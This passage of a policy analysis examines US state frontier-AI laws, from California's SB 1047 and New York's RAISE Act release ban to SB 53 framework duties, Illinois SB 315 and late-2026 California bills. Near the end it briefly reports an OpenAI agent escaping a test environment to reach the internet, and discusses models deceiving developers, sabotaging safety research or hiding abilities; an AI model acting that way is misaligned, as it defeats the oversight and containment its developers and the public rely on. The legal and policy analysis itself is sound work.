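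The Frontier Model Division was to review the certificates each year, publish summaries, issue guidance, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general. No version of the bill let the Division approve or refuse a release. The June amendments moved the Division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency and put a five-member board above it.

Anthropic asked the legislature to drop the Division, and Calvin says stakeholders were worried about too much institutional overhead. The August amendments abolished the Division and gave three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. They kept the board and expanded it to nine members.

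The bill left no one to take over the job of reviewing every developer's filing. The statements would have gone to the attorney general, who could read them but didn't have to, and the bill gave the office no technical staff. This is a serious loss in a scheme built on self-assessment, because an expert reader is most likely to notice that a company has left out an obvious test. The yearly audits would have made up for part of it.

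Anthropic had also asked the legislature to remove the requirement that computing-cluster operators check their customers, but the enrolled bill kept it.

### The ban that reached the governor

The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 and the Senate agreed the next day. After seven months of amendments, the bill still said that a developer "shall not" use or release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

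The enrolled text widened the ban in one respect, extending it to most internal use. The July version had covered commercial and public use, and the law firm Foley (2024) pointed out that it did not mention private or non-profit use, which left the status of in-house models unclear.

It had also become narrower. The change from "can cause" to "will cause" shifted the test from what the model could do to what was likely to happen. If a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but sits behind reliable filters, there may be a high risk that it can help a poisoner but a low risk that it will. The phrase "materially enable" excluded trivial help. According to Calvin, the developer would be responsible for a modified model only if the original had materially helped the person who misused it, which met another part of the open-source developers' objection.

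The ban and the other safety duties did not apply to a product to the extent that they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal government entity.

The August amendments also made the clause harder to enforce by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. But the clause was still a release condition, because a company that concluded from its own tests that the risk was unreasonable would have broken the law by releasing the model.

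The amendments persuaded some critics but not others. Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, mainly arguing that Congress rather than the states should regulate frontier models. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support its requirements, and that the bill would harm open-source development.

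Only the objection about testing challenged the release condition itself, because a developer that cannot measure a risk cannot tell whether the ban applies. OpenAI's objection would also have applied to a state law that only required companies to publish reports.

### Did Newsom object to the ban?

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). In his veto message, he summarised the bill as requiring safeguards and policies to prevent catastrophic harm and creating the Board of Frontier Models, but he did not mention the ban on release.

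Newsom's main objection was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He thought that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that regulating only the large ones could give the public a "false sense of security". This is a reason to change the definition of a covered model, perhaps to include more models, but not a reason to let a company release a large model that poses an unreasonable risk.

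He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards even to basic functions. This was a fair criticism of the protocols and audits, which every covered developer had to pay for, but a poor one of the ban, which applied only when a model's risk was unreasonable. The limited duty exemption, which the Assembly had removed three months earlier, would have met part of this objection by lifting most duties from models that lacked dangerous capabilities.

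Newsom's last reason was that regulation should rest on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Of his reasons, this comes closest to addressing the ban, since a developer needs good evidence to judge whether a risk is unreasonable. But he directed it at the bill as a whole, and he also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face clear, enforceable consequences.

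The veto is therefore weak evidence about release conditions. Newsom may have disliked the ban and chosen not to say so, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left it out. But the veto message doesn't show that Newsom rejected SB 1047 because of the ban, or that the bill would have become law without it.

### What a developer can truthfully certify

Different versions of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify three kinds of claims. The certificate before training was a forecast about a model that did not yet exist. The later certificate of compliance included an opinion that the risk was not unreasonable. Both certificates also included facts, such as which tests the company had run and how the model had scored.

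An officer can swear to facts about testing, and an outsider can check them. A useful certificate would therefore list the tests, their dates and results, the safeguards in place during testing, and any result that exceeded a limit in the company's own protocol. It should also name the person who decided to release the model. If the officer must also give an opinion, the law should require reasons for it and punish the officer only if the opinion is dishonest. A forecast is defensible only when it is based on a comparison with models that others have already tested, as in the bill's original shortcut.

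The bill also got the timing of tests wrong at first by requiring developers to specify their tests in detail before training. Calvin explains that testing can be iterative, so a company might not know in advance which tests it will need. Under the August amendments, developers would instead have recorded the specific tests and results before deployment, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. That record would have been a much better basis for a certificate than a plan written months earlier.

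SB 1047 never required developers to certify safety before releasing a model. Even in the enrolled version, the first statement of compliance was due up to 30 days after the developer began using or releasing the model. Only the outside auditor's certificate in the June text would have delayed a release, and the legislature dropped that requirement before it could take effect. A bill meant to make release wait for certification has to say so, which a drafter could do in one sentence: "A developer may not deploy a covered model until it has filed the statement required by this section."

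An exemption needs plain wording. In SB 1047 it came first in the list of duties, began with "shall" and carried a threat of perjury, so companies understandably mistook it for a requirement. It would have been safer to put the exemption after the duties and add that a developer who does not claim it may still train and deploy the model by meeting those duties.

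## Forbidding release above a stated level of risk: New York's RAISE Act

SB 1047 combined its release ban with statements of compliance, audits and a shutdown duty. New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban with far fewer accompanying requirements, which makes it easier to see how a legal limit on risk works. Assembly Member Alex Bores, a former data scientist, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Bores introduced the Assembly version in March 2025, and both chambers passed the bill on June 12.

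One sentence of the passed text, which AGORA reproduces, bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model if deployment "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

### What the sentence forbids

The ban probably continued to apply after release day, because "deploy" covered using a model as well as releasing it. If a company released a model in January and learned in April of a reliable way around the model's filters, the company would still be deploying it in May, at a higher risk than before.

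"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did the same.

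This leaves out some very large harms. If criminals used a model to write malicious code and then themselves directed a $2 billion attack on hospitals, the damage would not have counted. Before the bill passed, Bores said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *The RAISE Act*, that the bill did not require companies to consider cyber risk, since "maybe that ship has sailed". He slightly overstated this, because an attack that the model carried out alone would probably have counted.

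When a person misused the model, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were also a substantial factor in it and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. Better design, security or safety protocols must also have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm.

The bill clearly allowed some risk, but it did not define "unreasonable risk" or give a probability or list of factors for judging it. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that this is awkward for rare disasters. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people sounds negligible, but it amounts to 100 expected deaths, and the bill did not specify whether a developer should judge the risk by its probability or by the expected deaths.

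### Who judges the risk, and on what evidence

Two descriptions of the bill differ on who would decide whether a model's risk is unreasonable. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) describes a ban on releasing a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk.

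Neither is quite right, because a judge would have had the last word if the attorney general challenged the developer's decision.

The main evidence about a model's risk would have come from its developer. Before release, the developer had to adopt a safety protocol with a detailed testing procedure and record its tests and results fully enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could ask to see the protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. But no clause let the office ask for the test results, the most important evidence, so it would have needed a subpoena or a lawsuit to get them.

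The attorney general could have acted before anyone was hurt, since deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk was itself the violation. But the office would usually have learned of a release when the public did, so it could more easily have forced a dangerous model's withdrawal than prevented its release.

The ban differs from a rule that a developer must finish testing before release. Suppose a company tests its model thoroughly for six months and finds that the model can steal large sums from banks without human help, and that no available safeguard reliably prevents this. A testing rule would let the company release the model once the tests were done, whereas New York's ban would have prohibited the release.

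A company could also skip its tests and release a harmless model without breaking the ban. It would still break the separate duties to adopt a protocol and put it into practice, so a drafter who wants both careful testing and safe releases needs a clause for each.

### What each version dropped

The New York State Senate website has the text as introduced in March 2025, the first amended version from early June, and the chapter amendment. The governor signed the text as the legislature passed it, so those two stages share a column.

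| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Print A, early June 2025 | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deployment at an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Safety protocol before a company trains the model that would make it a large developer | Yes, published | Yes, sent to the state | No | No |
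| Contracts that shift liability to users | Void | Void | No provision | No provision |
| Test records detailed enough to repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only published summaries of risk assessments |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency power to write rules | No | No | No | Yes |

The legislature removed most of the supporting duties, including the audit requirement, before the bill reached the governor. MultiState reports that the audit requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. In the week after the bill passed, California's working group on frontier models published a final report that recommended third-party audits.

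Removing the audit requirement weakened the ban. The auditor would have had to check compliance with every requirement in section 1421, including the ban, so someone outside the company would have had to consider each year whether its models posed an unreasonable risk. This review would often have come after release, but the auditor would have seen the unredacted test records, which the attorney general had no express right to request.

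The whistleblower section mattered less. Bores told MultiState that New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. That law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. While the ban was in the bill, an employee who reported an unreasonably risky release would have been reporting a violation of law. Without it, the employee may need to reasonably believe that the release poses a substantial and specific danger. Removing the ban therefore also narrowed the protection that was supposed to make the whistleblower section unnecessary.

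On the podcast, Bores said the bill largely let companies "grade their own homework", with two checks, the outside audit and the reasonableness standard. The legislature removed the audit in June 2025, and the chapter amendment removed the ban that applied the reasonableness standard to releases.

### How Hochul replaced the text

Industry groups started lobbying against the bill before it passed. AI Alliance's *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act* (2025), written for open-source developers and sent to legislative leaders on June 10, warned that the bill would weaken New York's position as a centre for AI. A week later the trade association NetChoice asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, its policy director, Hedger (2025), argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, blame developers for other people's crimes and punish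 them under standards too vague to follow. He also argued that requiring companies to describe potential harms would compel speech, an objection to the published protocol rather than the ban.

Some of the opposition was about companies the bill did not cover. Opponents warned about 9,000 startups, but *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a supporter's clause-by-clause commentary, pointed out that none of them would have had to do anything.

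By convention, New York's legislature holds a bill that the Senate passed first until the governor asks for it. Hochul did not receive this one until December, which gave her plenty of time to negotiate changes. MultiState calculates that she has negotiated chapter amendments, which the legislature passes after she signs the original bill, to about one in seven of the bills sent to her. No rule compels the legislature to pass the agreed changes, but no legislature has refused.

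City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gives the fullest account of the negotiation. Hochul first proposed replacing the entire bill with text copied almost word for word from California's SB 53. SB 53 has no release ban, so her proposal dropped New York's without singling it out. She treated the proposal as her best offer, but the sponsors would not accept so much weakening, and the talks stalled for a time.

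The sponsors eventually won several changes to Hochul's text. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a reasonable belief that one had occurred would be enough to require a report. Safety frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each risk, while Hochul's version had required only a description of its approach. A new state office would oversee the law. But the sponsors did not get the ban back, and they lost the test based on computing costs, which would have covered developers with little revenue, including some in China.

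Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She called the agreed changes "clarifications", a poor description of an agreement to repeal the whole article and write another. The passage on the changes in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists standardised frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and the new office, but does not mention the end of the ban.

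Her other public reason was uniformity. According to Global Relay, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". There is a good case for uniform reporting rules, since two formats and two deadlines cost companies more than one of each. Bores had accepted the same reasoning on an earlier bill about employees' inventions, when he copied a California law exactly to spare companies a second set of rules.

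Uniformity with California is a weaker reason to drop the ban. A company that already refuses to release unreasonably dangerous models would not have to change anything in New York. Opponents could answer that a New York court might find a risk unreasonable when California had no objection, forcing the company to withhold the model from New York or from the whole country. That would be a real drawback, but only for a model that a court had found unreasonably likely to contribute to a mass-casualty or billion-dollar harm. The final deal was not uniform anyway, because New York kept its shorter reporting deadline.

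The bill's sponsors praised the result, Gounardes as the strongest law in the country and Bores as proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". They had improved on Hochul's offer, but most of what they won helps the state find out about dangers and incidents, and none of it lets the state forbid a release because the risk is too high.

### Was the ban ever in force?

On a plain reading of the effective-date clauses, the ban was in force for eight days. The bill Hochul signed was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from the day after December 19, 2025, that was March 19, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* gives the same date.

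The legislature introduced the chapter amendment on January 6 and finished passing it on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul could have kept the ban from taking effect by signing the amendment within a week, but she signed it on March 27. The ban was therefore in effect, at least formally, from March 19 to March 26.

Two clauses at the end of the New York State Senate text of the amendment set the dates. Section 3 changed the original act's effective date to January 1, 2027, and this change took effect immediately. The old article is repealed and the new one adopted on the same date that the original act takes effect. The most sensible reading is that the ban stopped applying on March 27, 2026, and that the new article replaces it on January 1, 2027, before it can apply again.

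The wording is untidy because it postpones an act that had already taken effect. A lawyer could argue that changing a start date after it has passed does not suspend the law, so the ban would remain in force until the repeal. A court would probably reject this argument, since the legislature clearly meant to delay everything until 2027.

A company might still be liable for a release during those eight days, because New York law generally preserves penalties incurred before a repeal. But the legislature also rewrote the start date, so a court might treat the act as never having taken effect. The question is unlikely to matter unless someone can show that a model deployed in that period posed an unreasonable risk. Drafters can avoid the problem by setting the original bill's start date well after the legislature expects to pass the amendment.

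### Is "unreasonable" too vague?

Hedger called the bill's standards "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with virtually infinite uses. He wrote that developers cannot foresee every misuse, and compared them to car makers, who are not liable when a driver speeds.

The bill covered weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes that a model commits by itself, and it excluded misuse that was unforeseeable or that the developer could not reasonably have prevented. The comparison with cars also weakens his argument. A car maker is not liable for every speeding driver, but it can be liable for a badly designed fuel tank that explodes in a foreseeable crash, even if another driver caused the crash.

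Bores's reply to the charge of vagueness was that courts already use a "reasonable person" standard. Negligence law requires drivers and surgeons to take reasonable care without listing everything they must do. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand put the idea as a formula. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

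B < P × L

Product-safety law uses almost the same words as the New York ban, and it applies them before an accident happens. Under the federal Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must tell the government immediately if it learns that its product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Federal vehicle-safety law also defines safety in terms of unreasonable risk, and manufacturers have worked under both laws for decades.

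This answers the claim that nobody can comply with such a standard, but it does not fully answer Hochul's complaint about specificity. "Unreasonable" is workable for cars because courts have decided thousands of cases and regulators have written detailed standards. Frontier AI has no such body of cases yet, and the probability of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a brake. Bores also said that about as many people had asked him for more detail as for less, which he took as a sign of good balance. This is weak evidence, since a badly drafted clause can also draw equal complaints from both sides.

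A better response to the complaint would have been to keep the ban and let an agency explain it. The June text gave no agency the power to write rules, but the amended act gives that power to the new office. If the ban had remained, the office could have published examples of acceptable and unacceptable risks. Developers will still have to interpret vague terms in the amended act, which refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" and to statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

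### A model that gives some help with a biological weapon

In June 2025, the New York State Senate release *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, from Gounardes's office, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI also thought the model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. A case like the following, which uses invented numbers, was therefore already a realistic possibility.

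A developer asks 40 volunteers with no training in biology to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Twenty use only the internet, and two of them write plans that experts consider workable. The other twenty use both the internet and the model without its safeguards, and six of them write workable plans. The developer then adds filters, which block 98% of dangerous requests.

The attorney general would argue that the filters are weaker than they sound. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). The model also seems to have tripled the number of workable plans, and an attack could kill thousands of people.

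The developer would reply that the difference between two successes and six could easily be chance in such a small trial. It could suspend any account after five blocked requests, which would cut an attacker's chance to about 10% per account. An attacker with a workable plan would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make a weapon. The model might also help thousands of legitimate researchers develop vaccines.

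Hand's formula helps show where they disagree. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a round figure close to those federal agencies use, the total loss is $100 billion. The developer's expert thinks release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack, for an expected loss of $10 million. The state's expert thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $100 million. If withholding the model would cost $50 million, the formula supports release under the developer's estimate but a ban under the state's.

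A cheaper precaution could let the court resolve the case without deciding which expert was right. Suppose the developer could spend $2 million to limit detailed virology answers to verified researchers, and that this would remove 90% of the risk. This restriction would reduce the expected loss by $9 million on the developer's estimate and $90 million on the state's, so releasing the model without it would be unreasonable on either estimate. The remaining expected loss would be $1 million or $10 million, well below the $50 million cost of withholding the model. The court could then bar the current version and allow the restricted one.

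This would not work if the attack could start a pandemic. With 10 million deaths instead of 10,000, every expected loss would be a thousand times larger, and the restricted model would still fail under either estimate. The two sides would then have to argue about whether a pandemic was plausible enough to include, and a judge might reasonably hesitate to use a formula to decide that.

Harm caused by an attacker would count only if the attack was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This may give the developer its best argument, because an attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance is not probable in the ordinary sense. If a court read the word that way, the ban would rarely apply to biological misuse, even though this was one of the main dangers the sponsors had in mind. The attorney general could answer that "probable" concerns the kind of conduct a developer should expect, and that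 a court should not read it so strictly that the ban has almost no use.

The looser test in the two earlier texts would have avoided this dispute, because a model that really tripled the number of workable plans would probably have made an attack "substantially easier or more likely". A drafter who wants a ban to cover cases like this should require the misuse to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable, and leave out the word "probable".

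## What remains when the ban is dropped: duties to publish and follow a safety framework

Hochul replaced New York's ban with a requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it, as California had already required in SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. None of the three laws forbids releasing a model on the ground that it is too dangerous. But each lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so if a developer commits in its framework to withholding a model under certain conditions, the state can enforce that commitment.

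Senator Scott Wiener based the California version on the advice of Newsom's working group and announced the disclosure duties on July 9, 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" when they deploy models. But no operative section requires due care, so a developer does not break the act merely by being careless.

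### The three laws compared

| Duty | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Framework contents | Ten topics | The same topics, "in detail" | The same topics |
| Transparency report | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
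| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
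| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The ten topics include how the developer sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies above them, how it secures unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The developer must also explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". If it promises not to run an unsafe model internally, it must keep that promise. This is an advantage over most release bans, which apply only when outsiders get access.

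Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, though no official has to read it before the model is released. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

In Illinois, the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the state Senate passed, sets no separate start date for the transparency report. During 2027, a large developer would apparently have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois did not yet require. It would probably use its California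 framework.

The Illinois text directly forbids a deployment in only one sentence, which matches New York's rule that a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file.

The audit is the main thing Illinois added. The auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the framework section. That section includes the duty to follow the framework, so the auditor must check whether the developer kept any promises it made about deployment. The auditor does not have to decide whether those promises were strict enough, and the yearly report may arrive months after a release.

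An Illinois audit could still help other states enforce their laws. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers release their models nationwide. If a company publishes one framework for all three states, California's attorney general could learn of a breach of it from the public version of the Illinois audit.

SB 53 does not require audits, but it does require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. A later California law, SB 813, may make assessors easier to find. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that it was enacted on September 9, 2026, and the California State Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026) describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks.

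### How a framework can hold up a release

Suppose a developer's framework contains this invented sentence: "We will not deploy a model that reaches our biological-weapons threshold until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and failed." The law could then hold up a release as follows:

1. The developer tests a new model and finds that it reaches the threshold.
2. The framework now requires the developer to withhold the model until the outside testers have finished.
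3. After 120 hours, the testers find a reliable way around the safeguards.
4. A competitor launches a similar model, and the developer releases its own without fixing the problem.
5. The developer has failed to comply with its framework, and the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

If a company had to follow its published safety framework, a judge would only have to compare what the company promised with what it did. The state would not have to prove that the release was dangerous. Under New York's June 2025 ban, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable, probably with experts on both sides. A precise promise is therefore easier to enforce than a general ban, and it lets the company know when it may release its model.

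The company would also struggle to hide the breach. In California and Illinois, its transparency report must summarise the steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model. All three laws prohibit materially false statements about compliance. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full versions for five years.

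The penalty sections in California and Illinois provide only for money, not for injunctions.

### How a company can avoid binding itself

The state can enforce only the commitments in the framework, and the developer chooses those commitments. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A developer could cover deployment by writing that its executives consider the test results before every release. It would then have to make sure they did, but they could approve the release whatever the results were.

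Small differences in wording matter a lot. The examples below are invented, and each assumes that a model has reached the developer's threshold but its safeguards are unfinished.

| Wording in the framework | Would a release break it? |
|---|---|
| "We will not deploy the model until the safeguards listed in Annex A pass their tests." | Yes |
| "We will not deploy the model unless our chief executive finds the remaining risk acceptable." | Only if the chief executive has not made that finding |
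| "We will not deploy the model without safeguards unless a competitor has released a comparable one." | Not once a competitor has done so |
| "We aim to apply safeguards appropriate to the model's capabilities." | Probably not |

A realistic concern is that a company's framework may let it relax its requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause can be reasonable, since withholding a model does less good when a similar one is already available. But it also means that a release by the least careful company can lead the others to loosen their own limits.

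A developer can also set its threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it soon. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and accepted industry practice. That requirement might embarrass a developer that set an absurdly high threshold, but it does not make the threshold unlawful.

A developer can rewrite a commitment that becomes inconvenient. All three laws require the company to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but they do not require it to wait before acting on the change. Suppose a company deletes its biological-weapons limit on March 1 and releases the model on March 2. It could argue that it had until March 31 to publish the new version. The attorney general could reply that the company must follow its published framework, so the old limit applied until the company replaced it on its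 website. The attorney general's reading is better, but the text of the laws does not settle which one is correct.

The duty to follow their own frameworks also gives companies a reason to set fewer or looser limits, because they can face a penalty for missing any of them. Companies must publish a justification for each material change, so public criticism may discourage them from weakening their frameworks. This will work only if customers, employees or investors care enough to object.

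New York has the best chance of reducing the problem without a new law. Its Department of Financial Services may write rules "as needed" to implement the act, while California has no broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York department may also add reporting and publication requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It could probably require each framework to specify which thresholds block deployment and what would allow deployment after that. It probably could not require a developer to have such a threshold, because the legislature removed the ban and a rule may only carry out the statute.

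Supporters of these laws argue that AI develops too quickly for strict, detailed rules to keep up, and AEI favours mandatory transparency as a first step for this reason. That argument justifies leaving test methods and capability thresholds out of a statute, but the statute could still specify what happens when a model crosses a threshold. For example, it could provide: "A large developer may not deploy a frontier model that reaches a capability threshold in its published framework until it has applied the safeguards that the framework specifies for that threshold. A change to the framework does not apply to a model whose testing began before the developer published the change." The law would also have to require companies to set at least one threshold for each kind of catastrophic risk, or a company could avoid the rule by setting none.

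### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a model in breach of its safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework.

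The framework required special safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that the model lacked this autonomy, though it said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

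The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model of its own already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, who had by then moved to the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The criticism of OpenAI's timing is persuasive, because a rule hardly binds a company that can decide what the rule means in the document accompanying a release. The argument about autonomy is less conclusive, since a high benchmark score does not prove that a model can work unsupervised for long periods. But OpenAI lacked a reliable test, which was a reason to apply the safeguards at least until it had one.

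SB 53 would not excuse a breach just because OpenAI had honestly misread its own framework. The act's good-faith exception covers only statements, and only if they were reasonable. It might therefore protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but not the release itself.

The act also has no rule for reading an ambiguous framework. A court might read it against OpenAI, as courts often read a contract against the party that drafted it. Or it might favour OpenAI, because courts tend to interpret laws narrowly when they impose penalties. Legislators could avoid this uncertainty by providing that the more protective reading applies unless the developer published a different one before it started testing the model.

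California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. It is therefore still unknown whether a court would enforce a framework's limit on deployment. Publication let outsiders compare the framework with the safety report and spot a possible breach. But they could not examine OpenAI's internal evidence about autonomy, which an auditor of the kind Illinois will require could have asked to see.

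Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that SB 53 tells companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. This fairly describes the minimum the law requires. The dispute arose only because OpenAI had gone further and put a substantive safeguard in its plan.

### California's December 2026 bills

The sponsors of the three state laws have asked AI companies for more. According to Capitol Releases, Wiener, Bores, Gounardes and Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen wrote to the companies urging them to make an agreement that outsiders could verify, rather than keep racing while governments caught up.

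California lawmakers opened their new session on December 7, 2026, with more than a dozen AI bills, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Of these, AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would most directly strengthen SB 53. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 53 in 2025.

AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). A developer could not lawfully release a model without this assessment, but a bad result would not automatically block the release. The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let the California Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, for example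 to contain a serious incident.

AB 1 would cover more companies than SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to *RTFB*, a commentator's reading of the bills (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would also count a company as a large developer if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of using revenue as the test. A laboratory with $30 million in revenue that spent $200 million on a training run in one year would be a large developer under AB 1 but not under SB 53.

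AB 1 would also widen incident reporting. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls is also reportable, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment through a software flaw and reached the internet, according to a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026). If nobody was hurt, OpenAI might not have had to report this, because exploiting a flaw is not clearly deception. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold. AB 1 would cover escapes like OpenAI's and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

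Senator Josh Becker's companion bill, SB 27, is aimed more at how quickly companies develop AI than at when they release it. Mowshowitz writes that it would limit the share of computing power companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The wait would be a condition on internal use, which SB 53 leaves to the developer's framework. Under SB 27, the government could later add limits on how fast capabilities advance.

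SB 11 would go further and impose a moratorium, probably the temporary one on self-improving AI described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Mowshowitz also lists SB 13, which he believes would build on AB 1.

All four bills are new, and California committees normally cannot act on a bill until 30 days after it is introduced, so the bills are unlikely to move before January 2027. AB 1 has strong early support. The Assembly's speaker is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz endorses both bills and expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form, but acknowledges that it has technical problems to fix. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who would decide whether to sign the bills, supports new AI rules, according to Focal News. That support does not commit him to signing any of the four, and legislators may change them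 considerably first.

### A checklist for framework duties

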